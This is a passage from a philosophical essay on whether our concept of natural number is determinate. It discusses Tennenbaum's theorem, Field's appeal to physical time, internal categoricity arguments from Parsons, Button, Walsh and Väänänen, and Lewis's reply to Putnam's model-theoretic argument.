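The infinite rule has a related problem. Speitel says the rule's list of premises doesn't presuppose the numbers, because it contains all the sentences of a certain shape that the grammar allows. But the grammar allows sentences of any finite length, so someone who doubts that "finite" has a definite meaning can also doubt which sentences are on the list.

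Speitel answers the charge of circularity by saying that notions can become definite together, each helping to fix the other. This is much like Shapiro's holism about logic and mathematics, and it has the same weakness, because the deviant reading of "infinitely many" also fits the late numbers perfectly. Carrara, Martino and Plebani (2016) avoid the charge by treating finiteness as a primitive notion that people have, but this leaves finiteness unexplained.

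### Tennenbaum's theorem

A function on the natural numbers is computable if some program gives its value for every input after finitely many steps. One can label the elements of a countable nonstandard model 0, 1, 2 and so on. The model's addition then becomes a function from pairs of labels to labels, and one can ask whether a program could compute it. Stanley Tennenbaum answered this in 1959. Hermes and Kirst (2023), in *An Analysis of Tennenbaum's Theorem in Constructive Type Theory*, state his result as follows:

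*The only countable model of first-order Peano arithmetic with computable arithmetical operations is the standard model.*

If either addition or multiplication alone is computable, the model is isomorphic to the ordinary numbers. The sketch below slightly simplifies the proof in Smith's *Tennenbaum's Theorem* (2014).

It starts with two sets that no program can separate. Number all programs 0, 1, 2, and so on. Let A be the set of numbers n such that program n outputs 0 on input n, and let B be the set of those for which it outputs 1. Suppose program s separates them, meaning that it always outputs 1 or 0, with 1 for every member of A and 0 for every member of B. Run s on its own number. If it outputs 1, then s is in B, so it should have output 0. If it outputs 0, then s is in A, so it should have output 1. So no such program exists.

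Next, take a nonstandard model and a late number e in it. Let X be the set of ordinary numbers n such that, in the model, program n outputs 0 on input n within e steps. X contains all of A, because a real run that outputs 0 takes an ordinary number of steps, and e is larger than any ordinary number. X contains nothing in B, because a real run that outputs 1 also appears in the model, and Peano arithmetic proves that a program never gives two outputs for one input. If program n really runs forever on input n, then n may or may not be in X, because the model may contain a late halt for that program. So X separates A from B, and no program can decide which numbers belong to X.

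A single element of the model codes all of X. Peano arithmetic proves that for any numbers e and m there is a number c such that, for every k below m, the k-th prime divides c exactly when program k outputs 0 on input k within e steps. Multiplying together the primes that should divide c gives such a number. In the model, m can be the late number e, and the resulting c covers every ordinary k. Unlike an ordinary positive number, c can have infinitely many prime divisors.

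Finally, suppose a program could compute the model's addition. To find out whether 3 is in X, it needs to know whether 7 divides c, since 7 is prime number 3 if 2 is prime number 0. It goes through the elements d of the model until it finds one for which

$$c = \underbrace{d + \cdots + d}_{7} + \underbrace{1 + \cdots + 1}_{r}$$

for some r from 0 to 6. The search must end, because Peano arithmetic proves that any number can be divided by 7 with a remainder below 7. If r is 0, then 3 is in X, and otherwise it isn't. The same method works for every n, so the program could decide X, which is impossible. The model's addition is therefore not computable.

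Smith notes that the ordering of a nonstandard model can be computable, so the theorem depends on addition or multiplication. It also depends on induction. The Open Logic Project gives a nonstandard model of Q, a weaker theory with no induction axioms. The model consists of the ordinary numbers and one extra object that is its own successor. Any sum that includes the extra object equals that object, so addition is easy to compute. Induction rules out such an object, because 0 is not its own successor, and if a number is not its own successor, neither is the next one.

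### Numbers as things people calculate with

In 1965, Benacerraf required any model that could serve as the numbers to have the structure of 0, 1, 2 and so on, and a computable ordering. He later dropped the computability requirement. In *Computational Structuralism* (2005), Halbach and Horsten object that requiring the structure assumes what a theory of the numbers should explain. They instead require only computability, but of addition and multiplication as well as the ordering. They argue that objects would not be numbers if nobody could work out sums with them. By Tennenbaum's theorem, every model of Peano arithmetic that meets this requirement has the standard structure.

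The textbook definition of "computable" is about functions on natural numbers, so it can't help to explain what natural numbers are. Halbach and Horsten rely on an older, practical notion of following a procedure, which also covers testing whether a string of symbols is a well-formed formula, or whether a ball bearing still works. To apply the theorem, they need Church's thesis, that a Turing machine can compute any function people can compute by following a procedure.

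Procedures work on symbols, which people can tell apart by shape, but abstract numbers have no shape. Halbach and Horsten first consider models in which every object has a symbol. But checking this is as hard as checking that every object has an ordinary numeral, and that condition would exclude late numbers without any theorem. They therefore propose that the objects in an intended model are themselves symbols, and that arithmetic is about systems of notation people can calculate with, such as Arabic or Roman numerals.

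Unlike a categoricity theorem, the requirement that addition be computable excludes some relabelled models. In *Vom Zählen zu den Zahlen* (2012), Horsten imagines a system in which a shoe, a cat's hair, a star, some mud and infinitely many other objects stand in for the numbers in random order. The system has the right structure, but nobody could calculate with it. The requirement doesn't exclude every relabelled model. If "step" means every trillionth tick of the warehouse clock, addition on the labels of those ticks is as easy as before. No requirement on addition affects what "human" stands for, either.

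Halbach and Horsten admit that their method works only for arithmetic, since they know of nothing comparable for sets. They think this may be an advantage, because people seem to know much better what they mean by "number" than by "set". In *The Intended Model of Arithmetic*, Quinon and Zdanowski defend a similar argument using a psychological version of Church's thesis.

### Whether "computable" presupposes the numbers

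In *The Philosophical Significance of Tennenbaum's Theorem*, Button and Smith (2012) accept that the argument is sound but deny that it would help anyone who doubts that we have a definite notion of number. They compare it with a much easier theorem, which says that a model of Peano arithmetic is standard if every element has only finitely many elements below it. Nobody would offer this theorem to such a doubter, because it relies on the notion of "finitely many". Tennenbaum's theorem relies on the same notion, because "computable" means that a program gives an answer after finitely many steps.

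The result is the same as with Dedekind's theorem. If a universe of sets has u among its natural numbers, a program that stops after u steps counts as halting there, so the only structure with computable addition in that universe contains u.

Walter Dean had noticed the problem in a 2002 paper that defended the argument from Tennenbaum's theorem. According to Button and Smith, he observed that it also affects notions such as polynomial time, which limits a program's running time to c·nᵏ steps for an input of size n, with c and k fixed. In a nonstandard model, every computable set counts as decidable in polynomial time, because c and k can be nonstandard numbers. Dean hoped that the real limits on what people can compute would fix the meaning of these notions. He developed a more sophisticated argument from complexity theory, but later had reservations about it.

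In response to the appeal to real limits, Button and Smith argue that people are good at adding fairly small numbers and can't add the rest. To say that addition is computable for all numbers, we have to say what people could do in principle, given any finite amount of time, which relies on the notion of finiteness again.

Horsten answers that a child needs no concept of finiteness to learn addition. The child only has to use the method, not say that it always works, and the world ensures that each calculation ends. Horsten contrasts this with a teacher who tries to exclude late numbers by telling the class that they can reach every number by counting. The children would understand this only if they already had the standard concept of number.

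This contrast is weaker than it looks. Every sum that anyone has worked out with ordinary numerals is also correct in every nonstandard model, so the sums don't rule out any of these models. The method excludes u only if it applies to all numbers. Horsten says that this is part of the lesson, because the teacher explains how to add "any two natural numbers". But "any" plays the same role as "every" in the teacher's remark about counting, and it is unclear why a child could understand one but not the other.

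### Field's appeal to physical time

In papers from 1994 and 1998, the philosopher Hartry Field argued that the physical world could supply the sequence that human practice does not. Franzen (1998), in *Comments on a paper by Hartry Field*, sets out the argument. It begins with an assumption about time:

*Consider sequences of events that have a first and a last member, with at least a second between any two. There are arbitrarily long finite sequences of this kind, but no infinite ones.*

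If this is true, there are finitely many A's exactly when one can match each A to a different event in some set that has an earliest and a latest event and whose events are all at least a second apart.

Suppose that "event", "earlier" and "a second apart" keep their ordinary meanings in a model that contains a late number u. In the model, the numbers below u count as finitely many, so each of them must have its own event. These events must all fall between a first and a last one, with at least a second between any two. But there are infinitely many numbers below u, and no two events are far enough apart to fit infinitely many others between them at that spacing. So no such model exists. The argument requires only this one assignment of events to numbers, whereas second-order logic requires all subsets.

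Field's proposal needs three assumptions. Time has to go on forever, or some finite sets would be too large to match with events and would wrongly count as infinite. No two events can be infinitely many seconds apart, or some infinite sets would count as finite. The physical terms must also already have definite meanings. Speitel notes that Field offers the assumption about time as only one option among several. Any physical sequence with the structure of 0, 1, 2 and so on would do, if people could single it out.

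Field (1998) accepts in *Franzen on "which undecidables have determinate truth value"* that if no such assumption is true, we would have to learn to live with a radically indeterminate notion of finiteness. He adds in a later message that a generalisation about numbers might then not be determinately true, even if it held for every genuine natural number. So if time will end, or contains infinite intervals, and nothing else in nature has the right structure, there may be no fact about whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. That is very hard to believe. Field called his proposal "not entirely attractive", as Speitel reports, but said he knew of none better.

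Franzen objects that the assumption contains the word "finite". Someone who finds "finitely many numbers" indefinite will find "finitely many events" just as indefinite, however definite events are. Field replies that he meant to help a different reader, one who is already inclined to think that "finite" is definite but can't see how it could be, given that meaning depends on use and that everything we accept about finiteness has nonstandard models. Franzen answers that he then can't see in what sense Field is extending the definiteness of physical words to "finite".

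Field's reply seems right but incomplete. If time really has the required structure, that structure constrains the models whether or not anyone can describe it without the word "finite". The philosopher Charles Parsons, whom Speitel quotes, raises a harder objection. He asks why people should be any better at forming a physical concept that excludes late numbers if they cannot form a mathematical one. Field needs words such as "second" to pick out real intervals, and he has to explain how they do so.

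### Practice and physics against "just more theory"

| Addition | Why it excludes a late number u | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| "Finitely many" | Infinitely many numbers lie below u | The meaning of "finite" |
| "Exactly as many" | As many numbers lie below u as below u + 1 | Which one-to-one matchings exist |
| Infinitely long sentence | u is not on the list | How the list continues |
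| Omega rule | It does so only if it covers the predicate "reachable from 0" | What counts as every case |
| Rules for "infinitely many" | They make "infinitely many" true of the numbers below u | A definite list of premises, or a definite range of relations |
| Computable addition | No model containing u has computable addition | "Finitely many steps" |
| Physical time | Too few spaced events fit between any two | Unending time without infinite intervals, and definite physical words |

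Putnam could treat the first three additions as more sentences to reinterpret. He could do the same with the statement that addition is computable, since Horsten concedes that Peano arithmetic still has nonstandard models after we add this statement. Using a method of addition is an action, so it has no words to reinterpret. But people have done only finitely many sums, and the appeal to practice needs to cover all of them, including those nobody has done. It can do so only with words such as "any" and "in principle", which Putnam can reinterpret as "just more theory". Horsten replies that explanations have to be given in a language we already understand, and that he wants to know how we came to refer to the numbers, assuming that we do. This is a reasonable project, but it sets aside the sceptic's question of whether we do.

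An appeal to physical time works better here. If time never ends, it contains an unending sequence of seconds that doesn't depend on what anyone says, does or could do in principle. Putnam would then have to challenge the physical vocabulary, by asking what makes "second" refer to seconds. An answer could at least start from how people use clocks to time things, and nobody has a comparable starting point for "all subsets". The drawback is that this approach makes the meaning of arithmetic depend on cosmology.

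The writer of the warehouse specification would need to assume much less, because the system's steps are physical events, while the numbers are abstract. If "step" already refers to the ticks of a real clock, and each tick takes at least some fixed time, then a late halt would have to happen infinitely many seconds after the stop command. The writer can exclude this by assuming only that no two events are infinitely many seconds apart. That would work even if time came to an end, and the writer would not have to settle what "finite" means in mathematics.

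## Uniqueness proved inside the language

Dedekind's theorem is about models, so anyone who relies on it has to say which models count, and Putnam can ask what fixes the answer. But we can also state and prove, within second-order logic itself, that any two systems satisfying the Peano axioms are isomorphic. This statement doesn't mention models, so the proof doesn't require choosing between full and Henkin semantics. Logicians call this result internal categoricity. According to Button and Walsh, Charles Parsons seems to have been the first to use such a result, in 1990, and Walmsley seems to have named it in 2002.

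### One sentence and its proof

In the earlier axioms, 0 and S were fixed symbols and the numbers filled the whole domain. Now let N, 0 and S all be variables, with N for a set, 0 for an object and S for a function. The axioms become a condition that some triples meet and others do not:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{PA}(N,0,S):\quad & N(0)\wedge\forall x\,(N(x)\rightarrow N(S(x)))\\
&\wedge\ \forall x\,(N(x)\rightarrow S(x)\neq 0)\\
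&\wedge\ \forall x\,\forall y\,\big((N(x)\wedge N(y)\wedge S(x)=S(y))\rightarrow x=y\big)\\
&\wedge\ \forall X\,\big[\big(X(0)\wedge\forall x\,((N(x)\wedge X(x))\rightarrow X(S(x)))\big)\rightarrow\forall x\,(N(x)\rightarrow X(x))\big]
\end{aligned}$$

A second condition expresses that a relation F matches one such triple with another. Here ∃! means "there is exactly one":

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{Iso}(F):\quad & \forall x\,\big(N_1(x)\rightarrow\exists! y\,(N_2(y)\wedge F(x,y))\big)\\
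&\wedge\ \forall y\,\big(N_2(y)\rightarrow\exists! x\,(N_1(x)\wedge F(x,y))\big)\\
&\wedge\ F(0_1,0_2)\\
&\wedge\ \forall x\,\forall y\,\big((N_1(x)\wedge N_2(y)\wedge F(x,y))\rightarrow F(S_1(x),S_2(y))\big)
\end{aligned}$$

The theorem is a single sentence:

$$\forall N_1\,\forall N_2\,\forall 0_1\,\forall 0_2\,\forall S_1\,\forall S_2\,\big[\big(\mathrm{PA}(N_1,0_1,S_1)\wedge\mathrm{PA}(N_2,0_2,S_2)\big)\rightarrow\exists F\,\mathrm{Iso}(F)\big]$$

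With the abbreviations written out, it contains only variables and logical symbols. It doesn't mention sentences, truth or models.

The proof is Dedekind's, carried out with the comprehension axioms. Fischer and Zicchetti (2023), in *Internal Categoricity, Truth and Determinacy*, give a clear sketch. Let H(Z) abbreviate "Z is hereditary" in the sense of Dedekind's proof, with N₁ and N₂ in place of the two models. One comprehension axiom then supplies the smallest hereditary relation:

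$$\exists F\,\forall x\,\forall y\,\big(F(x,y)\leftrightarrow\forall Z\,(H(Z)\rightarrow Z(x,y))\big)$$

Dedekind's four steps show that F is the required match. A Henkin reading could block step 1 in the model-theoretic proof, but not here. Both structures belong to one language, and comprehension holds for every formula of that language, including "x is in N₁ and has a partner in N₂". The set of such x therefore exists, and induction applies to it.

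A computer could check that each step follows a rule, and no step depends on a view about what "every set" ranges over. But the proof needs a strong comprehension axiom, because the formula that defines F generalises over all relations, including F itself. Logicians call such definitions impredicative, and Parsons doubts this part of the proof.

### Number structures inside a Henkin model

The theorem is true in every Henkin model, including those with late numbers, because the comprehension axioms are true there and the rules preserve truth. Take the earlier model whose numbers include c, which comes after 0, 1, 2 and so on. Let N₁ be all the numbers of the model, with S₁(x) = x + 1, and let N₂ be the even ones, with S₂(x) = x + 2. Both satisfy PA. To check induction for N₂, suppose a set in the model's collection contains 0 and contains x + 2 for each even number x in it. The set of numbers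 whose doubles it contains is also in the collection. By ordinary induction, that second set contains every number, so the first contains every even number. The match F pairs each x with x + x, so 1 goes with 2, c goes with c + c, and the late numbers of N₁ go with those of N₂.

The numbers of this model can't all be matched with the ordinary numbers in a full model, because c has no partner. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies only to structures within the same model.

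Suppose a single Henkin model contained both series. By comprehension, the model would also contain F and the set of numbers in the late series that have an ordinary partner. That set would contain 0 and the successor of each of its members, but not c. Induction would therefore fail for the late series, which would no longer satisfy PA. So two number structures that satisfy the axioms in one model always match, but only because at least one of any mismatched pair would fail to satisfy them there.

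Any two full models can be combined without this problem, because their induction axioms already cover every set. Maddy and Väänänen use this to derive Dedekind's theorem from the internal theorem. They combine the domains of two full models into one larger full model, where the internal theorem implies that the two original models are isomorphic.

### Kurt and Michael

Parsons asked how one person could find out that another's numbers have the same structure as his own. He imagined two speakers, Kurt and Michael. Each has a predicate for "natural number", a name for zero and a word for "successor", and each accepts the Peano axioms stated in his own vocabulary. They communicate well enough for each to add the other's vocabulary to his own language. Kurt can then prove an instance of the theorem about his numbers and Michael's. He accepts his own axioms and Michael sincerely affirms the others,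 so Kurt concludes that the two number series have the same structure. If they disagree about an arithmetical sentence, only one of them can be right.

This argument doesn't answer Putnam. Button and Walsh insist that internal theorems can't explain how a language gets its semantics or refute someone who doubts that it has a definite one. Parsons responds to that doubt separately. He thinks that people can only answer semantic questions about their own language by using it, as in "'27' refers to 27". But Kurt can't learn anything about Michael this way, which leaves the danger of what Button and Walsh call mathematical solipsism. They read the theorem as Parsons's answer to that danger. It gives the two speakers a shared subject, but it doesn't show that their numbers are the same objects.

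Parsons wanted to prove uniqueness without second-order logic, because he considers numbers more elementary than sets. He relied instead on open-ended induction, as did Vann McGee and Shaughan Lavine. This is a commitment to accept an induction axiom for any predicate one later comes to understand, including predicates learned from other people, whereas first-order arithmetic limits induction to the formulas of a fixed language.

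Suppose Michael's numbers include a late number u that has no partner among Kurt's. Kurt introduces the predicate "is the partner of one of my numbers". It is true of Michael's zero, and whenever it is true of one of Michael's numbers, it is true of the next. But it isn't true of u. If Michael keeps his commitment, he must accept that the predicate is true of all his numbers, and therefore that u isn't one of them.

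Field asked what entitles Kurt to assume that Michael will accept his predicates and perform induction on them. Michael could refuse and still accept every induction axiom in his own language. Field also compared asserting an open-ended rule with asserting a second-order sentence that begins "for every set". A formal version of the rule drops the quantifier from the induction axiom and lets X stand for any subset of the domain. Button and Walsh describe this as only a change of notation. Parsons replies that the rule doesn't generalise over a fixed collection of predicates, because nobody has settled which predicates people will come to understand.

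Parsons's reply makes the rule easier to accept, but it also means the rule can exclude less. Open-ended induction excludes u only if someone like Kurt already has a predicate true of exactly the numbers reachable from 0. If no one ever comes to understand such a predicate, Michael can keep his commitment forever and still have u among his numbers.

Some evidence suggests that people don't all share the concept Parsons had in mind. Maddy and Väänänen discuss experiments by Josephine Relaford-Doyle and Rafael Núñez, who showed college students a picture proof that the first n odd numbers add up to n². In the picture, each odd number adds a border of dots to a square. The researchers then asked students who understood this and expected it to hold for 7 or 8 whether it might fail for some very large number. Only a third of the students with training in proofs ruled this out, and fewer than a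 tenth of the others did. Nearly 40% of the untrained students found an exception plausible, and one said "it's too hard to draw a million dots". If some of these students think that large numbers follow different rules, they don't accept induction in general, so a theorem about people who do accept it doesn't apply to them. But they may just have distrusted pictures as proofs.

### Väänänen's first-order version

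Kurt's predicate needs a definition. Suppose he and Michael use only first-order logic, with words for zero and successor, and each accepts induction for every formula in their combined vocabulary. Maddy and Väänänen show that this isn't enough. In one model of the combined theory, Kurt has the ordinary numbers and Michael has a nonstandard series. Exactly the same first-order sentences are true in this model as in one where both have the ordinary numbers, so all the induction axioms hold in it. But because the combined vocabulary has no word that links the two series, no formula can pair off all their members.

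Parsons linked the two series by introducing a new function f, with f(0) = 0 and f(S(x)) = S(f(x)), which takes Kurt's numbers to Michael's. With induction for formulas that contain f, Kurt can prove that f matches the two series. Fischer and Zicchetti point out that it is difficult to define f from the existing vocabulary instead of introducing it as new. The usual method uses a single number to code a finite list of numbers, but here the lists would have to contain objects from both series.

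Jouko Väänänen's solution is to add a third arithmetic, whose numbers make up the whole domain and include both Kurt's and Michael's. One of its numbers can code a finite list of pairs that starts with the two zeros and moves one place along in both series at each step. Kurt's number x then matches Michael's number y if some such list ends with (x, y). Väänänen proved that this formula defines a match:

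$$\mathrm{PA}\cup\mathrm{PA}_1(N_1)\cup\mathrm{PA}_2(N_2)\ \vdash\ \mathrm{Iso}_\phi(N_1,N_2)$$

PA is the third arithmetic, and the other two theories on the left are Kurt's and Michael's. Each has induction for formulas in the combined vocabulary. The right side is the statement that the formula φ defines a match, and ⊢ means that a first-order proof exists. The result holds even if the third arithmetic has late numbers, in which case the lists can be late too. In another version he dropped the third arithmetic but assumed that Kurt's and Michael's numbers are the same objects, perhaps in a different order.

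Maddy and Väänänen don't think either version gives Parsons what he wanted. In the version with the third arithmetic, Kurt reasons from a broader point of view than his own, one that covers both series. In the version without it, he has to know in advance that he and Michael are talking about the same objects. The theorems do show that uniqueness can be proved without second-order logic, provided there is a link between the two vocabularies. Comprehension supplies that link implicitly, while the first-order versions have to state it explicitly.

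Fischer and Zicchetti propose a different link, a predicate "true" governed by its own axioms. This predicate lets a first-order theory generalise about formulas, so that "the formula is true of x" can sometimes replace "x belongs to the set". They use it to prove a version of internal categoricity without impredicative comprehension. This should suit someone who shares Parsons's doubts about sets, if they accept truth as a primitive notion. The language remains just as open to reinterpretation, because the axioms for "true" are also sentences.

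### Intolerance

In their 2018 book *Philosophy and Model Theory*, Button and Walsh built a position called internalism on the second-order theorem. Their slogan was "metamathematics without semantics!" An internalist takes "there is a natural number structure" to mean that some N, 0 and S satisfy PA, rather than as a claim about models. The internalist asserts this outright in second-order language and draws conclusions from it with the rules of proof. Button and Walsh explored the view without endorsing it, though Button says he would choose it if forced to pick a philosophy of mathematics.

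Internalism appeals to Button partly because it would let a machine have the concept of number. Michael Dummett thought that this concept consists in its use in proofs, and that no formal system contains all the proofs we would accept. Button infers that if Dummett is right, either people are not machines or they do not have the concept. He doesn't want a philosophy of mathematics to commit him to either, so he uses only a system of proof that a computer can check. By Gödel's theorem, some arithmetical sentences can be neither proved nor refuted in such a system. Internalists hope to show that the concept of number is nevertheless precise.

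Their main tool is a consequence of the theorem that they call intolerance. Let φ be any sentence about 0 and S whose quantifiers are restricted to N. Matching structures agree about φ. So there can't be one number structure in which φ is false and another in which it is true, and the rules prove:

$$\forall N\,\forall 0\,\forall S\,(\mathrm{PA}(N,0,S)\rightarrow\varphi)\ \vee\ \forall N\,\forall 0\,\forall S\,(\mathrm{PA}(N,0,S)\rightarrow\neg\varphi)$$

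Either φ holds in every number structure or its negation does. The same is not true of groups, because the order in which one combines two elements never matters in some groups but can matter in others.

Button imagines two speakers, Solange and Tristan, who disagree about whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Solange can't dismiss the disagreement by saying that the claim is true of her numbers but not of his. If they share a logical language, one of them is wrong. Button calls a sentence determinate if we could not make it true by sharpening our concepts one way and false by sharpening them another. Intolerance implies that every arithmetical sentence is determinate in this sense.

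The result applies only to arithmetical sentences. In another of his examples, Solange is the zero of her series and Tristan is the zero of his, so "zero is hungry" may be true for her and false for him. Internalists must also assert that numbers exist. If nothing satisfied PA, both halves of the intolerance sentence would be trivially true, and every arithmetical sentence would count as both determinately true and determinately false.

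### Whether intolerance settles truth values

Button and Walsh concede that no internal theorem singles out a structure in the model theorist's sense, even up to isomorphism. Internalists therefore need "determinate" to mean something that doesn't depend on models. Several critics have argued that intolerance doesn't supply such a meaning.

Peter Kearney argues in *Mathematical determinacy and internal categoricity* (2020) that the step from the theorem to determinacy requires an extra premise, which he calls the Common System Assumption. He argues that this premise doesn't follow from the internalists' description of arithmetical practice as deduction in second-order arithmetic, and that assuming it begs the question. The Henkin models illustrate why some such premise is needed. Two communities could accept the same axioms and rules while their words fitted different Henkin models, and the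 theorem would hold in each community without relating its numbers to the other's.

Button accepts that he has no guarantee that Solange and Tristan share a logical language. But he finds it hard to see how they could fail to share one if they accept exactly the same rules of proof, since an internalist understands logical words through those rules and not through models. This position is consistent, and an internalist will therefore not describe the two communities as each having its own model. But it won't persuade anyone who thinks, as Putnam originally argued, that the same rules might leave "every set" with more than one meaning.

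Picollo and Waxman (2023), in *Internalism and the Determinacy of Mathematics*, grant that internalists can show that arithmetic has a unique structure, but deny that this gives every arithmetical sentence a determinate truth value. One of their objections is that the intolerance theorem is an infinite list of theorems, one for each φ. An internalist can prove of any given arithmetical sentence that it is determinate, but proving these instances doesn't prove the general claim that *every* such sentence is. Similarly, first-order Peano arithmetic proves of each number that it doesn't code a proof of a contradiction from the axioms, but can't prove that no number does.

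Button and Walsh reply that second-order arithmetic can express claims about formulas and proofs by coding them as numbers, and that it proves that for every φ there is a proof of the corresponding intolerance sentence. Picollo and Waxman respond that to get from "there is a proof of it" to "it is so" for every φ, the theory would have to prove that whatever its logic proves is true. By Löb's theorem, a consistent theory of this kind can't do that. Adding the missing principle as an infinite list of axioms produces a theory with no finite set of axioms, and the internal theorem can't be stated for such a theory because PA has to be a single formula.

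For many purposes this loss is small, because a specification has finitely many clauses and its writer can prove a separate intolerance sentence for each arithmetical claim in it.

The other objection from Picollo and Waxman applies even to single sentences. Let ρ be an arithmetical sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute. An internalist holds that ρ is either determinately true or determinately false. But if a sentence has a determinate truth value, something about how people use its words must explain it, at least in principle. Internalists appeal only to the use of the axioms and rules, which don't favour ρ over its negation. So whichever truth value ρ has, nothing could explain why it has that one.

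Picollo and Waxman compare this with vagueness. If a man loses his hair one strand at a time, classical logic implies that there is a last moment at which he isn't bald. On some theories of vagueness, it is determinate that there is such a moment, but no particular moment is determinately the last. Similarly, it can be determinate that ρ is either true in all number structures or false in all of them, even though ρ is neither determinately true nor determinately false.

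An internalist could reply that usage does settle ρ, in some way too complicated for anyone to trace. Some philosophers say this about "bald", where it is more plausible because small changes in how people use the word could move the boundary. Picollo and Waxman can't find any comparable small changes in arithmetical practice. An internalist could also deny that such facts need explaining, but that would be awkward for a view meant to show how people and machines could have precise concepts without special mental powers.

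The Henkin models support this objection. The intolerance sentence for ρ is true in all of them, but ρ itself is true in some and false in others. Maddy and Väänänen make the same point about the continuum hypothesis. They add that an internalist who has given up semantics shouldn't ask whether a sentence has a determinate truth value. Someone who sees mathematics as an activity of proving things should ask instead whether mathematicians will ever find a good new axiom that decides the sentence, and internal theorems give no assurance that they will.

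### Opposite conclusions about the continuum hypothesis

McGee extended the approach to sets in 1997. Zermelo's theorem leaves the height of the universe of sets open, but McGee assumed that the quantifiers cover absolutely everything and that the things that aren't sets form a set. He then proved internally that any two universes have matching pure sets (sets built up only from other sets). McGee concluded that every sentence about pure sets has a determinate truth value. Luca Incurvati questions whether one speaker is ever entitled to treat another's quantifiers as unrestricted.

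Väänänen also proved a first-order version for ZFC. It has two membership relations on one domain, and the axioms for each relation allow formulas that contain the other. The two universes are then isomorphic, so two people who accept the combined theory must agree about the continuum hypothesis. This looks like an argument that the hypothesis has a definite answer, made without appeal to "all subsets".

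Meadows (2025), in *Internal Categoricity and the Generic Multiverse*, proved that John Steel's theory MV is also internally categorical, for a suitable choice of axioms. MV describes many universes of sets, connected by forcing. The continuum hypothesis is true in some of these universes and false in others, and the question of whether it is true overall can't be expressed in the language of MV. Two people who use MV could therefore copy the argument used for ZFC and conclude that the hypothesis has no definite truth value. As Meadows says, internal categoricity can't show that the hypothesis is both determinate and indeterminate. At most it could help either group show that its position is coherent.

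Whether a theory is internally categorical depends partly on how its axioms are written. Two lists of axioms can have the same consequences in the original language and behave differently once a second speaker's vocabulary enters the axioms. Steel's own list of axioms for MV isn't internally categorical, but a different list with the same theorems is. This is not a special problem for MV, because ZFC and first-order Peano arithmetic also have lists of axioms that are not internally categorical. Internal categoricity is therefore a poor guide to whether a theory has a fixed subject matter.

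### The theorem in a proof assistant

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof against a small set of rules. Its logic is a type theory rather than second-order logic, but the internal theorem carries over easily. A user can define a number structure as a type with a zero and a successor function that meet three conditions: no successor is zero, different elements have different successors, and any predicate that holds of zero and passes from each element to its successor holds of every element. Lean's rules allow predicates that mention a second structure, so the user can define the smallest hereditary relation between any two such structures, follow Dedekind's steps, and have Lean confirm that the structures match. The theorem also implies that every number structure a user defines matches Lean's built-in type of natural numbers.

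None of this determines what Lean's language is about. One can interpret the language in a set theory somewhat stronger than ZFC. If that theory is consistent, the compactness argument gives it models whose natural numbers include late ones. In such a model, Lean's built-in type contains late numbers, and so does every other number structure defined in Lean. The theorem is still true there, and the same file proves it. Lean accepts the proof because each line follows from earlier lines by the rules, whichever numbers the symbols stand for.

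A user could try to exclude the late numbers by formalising model theory in Lean and proving Dedekind's original theorem about full models. But "full" would then mean that a model contains every subset that Lean's language can quantify over, and in the deviant interpretation those subsets do not include the set of numbers reachable from 0.

### Two parties who share a specification

Suppose the warehouse's operator and its software supplier each write a specification that includes the second-order axioms for steps in its own vocabulary. The operator's document implies that a certain scheduling program halts on a given input, and the supplier's implies that it never does. This is a disagreement about a sentence of arithmetic. Without the internal theorem, the supplier could claim that both documents are correct, because the program halts in the operator's numbers but not in the supplier's.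 Once they combine their vocabularies and accept induction for the combined language, the theorem makes their disagreement a contradiction that software can derive in finitely many steps. The contradiction doesn't show which document is wrong. If neither document settles whether the program halts, there is no contradiction and the theorem doesn't settle the question.

The parties don't need to agree on a theory of meaning to be protected from misunderstanding each other in this way, and one of them could be a machine. But they can agree and both be wrong about the world. If both sets of steps include late ones, the operator and the supplier will agree that the program halts even though nobody could ever watch it halt.

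The operator and the supplier can also agree on every arithmetical sentence while meaning different things by "step". If the operator counts every tick of the system's clock as a step and the supplier counts only every trillionth tick, the theorem matches the operator's tenth step with the supplier's. Both accept a deadline of ten steps, but the supplier's deadline falls centuries after the operator's.

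The warehouse specification has no axioms for "human" like Peano's for arithmetic. The parties could describe the six people and crates completely enough that any two descriptions would match, since a first-order sentence can do this for a finite domain. A proof that their descriptions match would show that each party counts three things as human, but the match could still pair the operator's Ann with the supplier's crate 1.

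## Causes and natural properties as limits on reference

A proof that two descriptions match can't settle whether the operator's "human" stands for Ann or for a crate. If anything settles it, it is probably something other than another sentence. David Lewis argued for this in *Putnam's Paradox*, the most influential reply to Putnam. He treats Putnam's conclusion, that an ideal theory cannot be false, as a paradox, like a proof that there are no people. He thinks nobody should believe it, so the task is to find the faulty premise.

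### Global descriptivism

The premise Lewis rejects is a theory of how words get their referents, but he accepts a modest version of it. Suppose a detective says that Jack the Ripper did certain things. The name is new, but the other words already have meanings. If exactly one person did those things, the name refers to that person. If nobody did all of them, it can refer to whoever comes closest, and if two people come equally close, its reference is indeterminate between them. A detective who suspects a couple can introduce two names at once by describing what Jack did, what Jill did and how the two are related. Lewis calls this descriptivism and thinks it is a large part of the truth about reference. But it explains only how people who already have some words that refer can get new ones.

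Global descriptivism applies the same method to every word at once. The story that introduces the words is now everything people believe, and an intended interpretation is any assignment of things to words that makes the story true. No words with settled meanings remain to constrain the new ones. If the story is consistent and the world contains enough things, such an assignment exists, so on this view almost any theory is true, whatever the world is like.

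Lewis points out that this argument doesn't need the theory to be ideal. By the same reasoning, a careless theory with no evidence behind it would be true just as easily as the best possible science. He takes this to refute global descriptivism. He concludes that there must be some further constraint on reference, which allows a theory to be false even when some assignment would make it true.

### Conforming to a constraint and stating it

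Suppose someone proposes a constraint C, for example that a word must have the right causal connection to whatever it refers to. Putnam adds the statement of C to the total theory and finds a deviant interpretation of the enlarged theory. Lewis replies that this misunderstands C, which requires an interpretation to conform to C itself rather than to make the statement of C true.

The shuffled reading keeps the sentence about what causes people to say "cat" true by changing what "causes" stands for. But Chad the cherry still doesn't cause people to say "cat", so the reading makes the statement of the constraint true while violating the constraint itself. Similarly, a driver doing 90 breaks a speed limit of 30 even if some reading of the sign allows 90.

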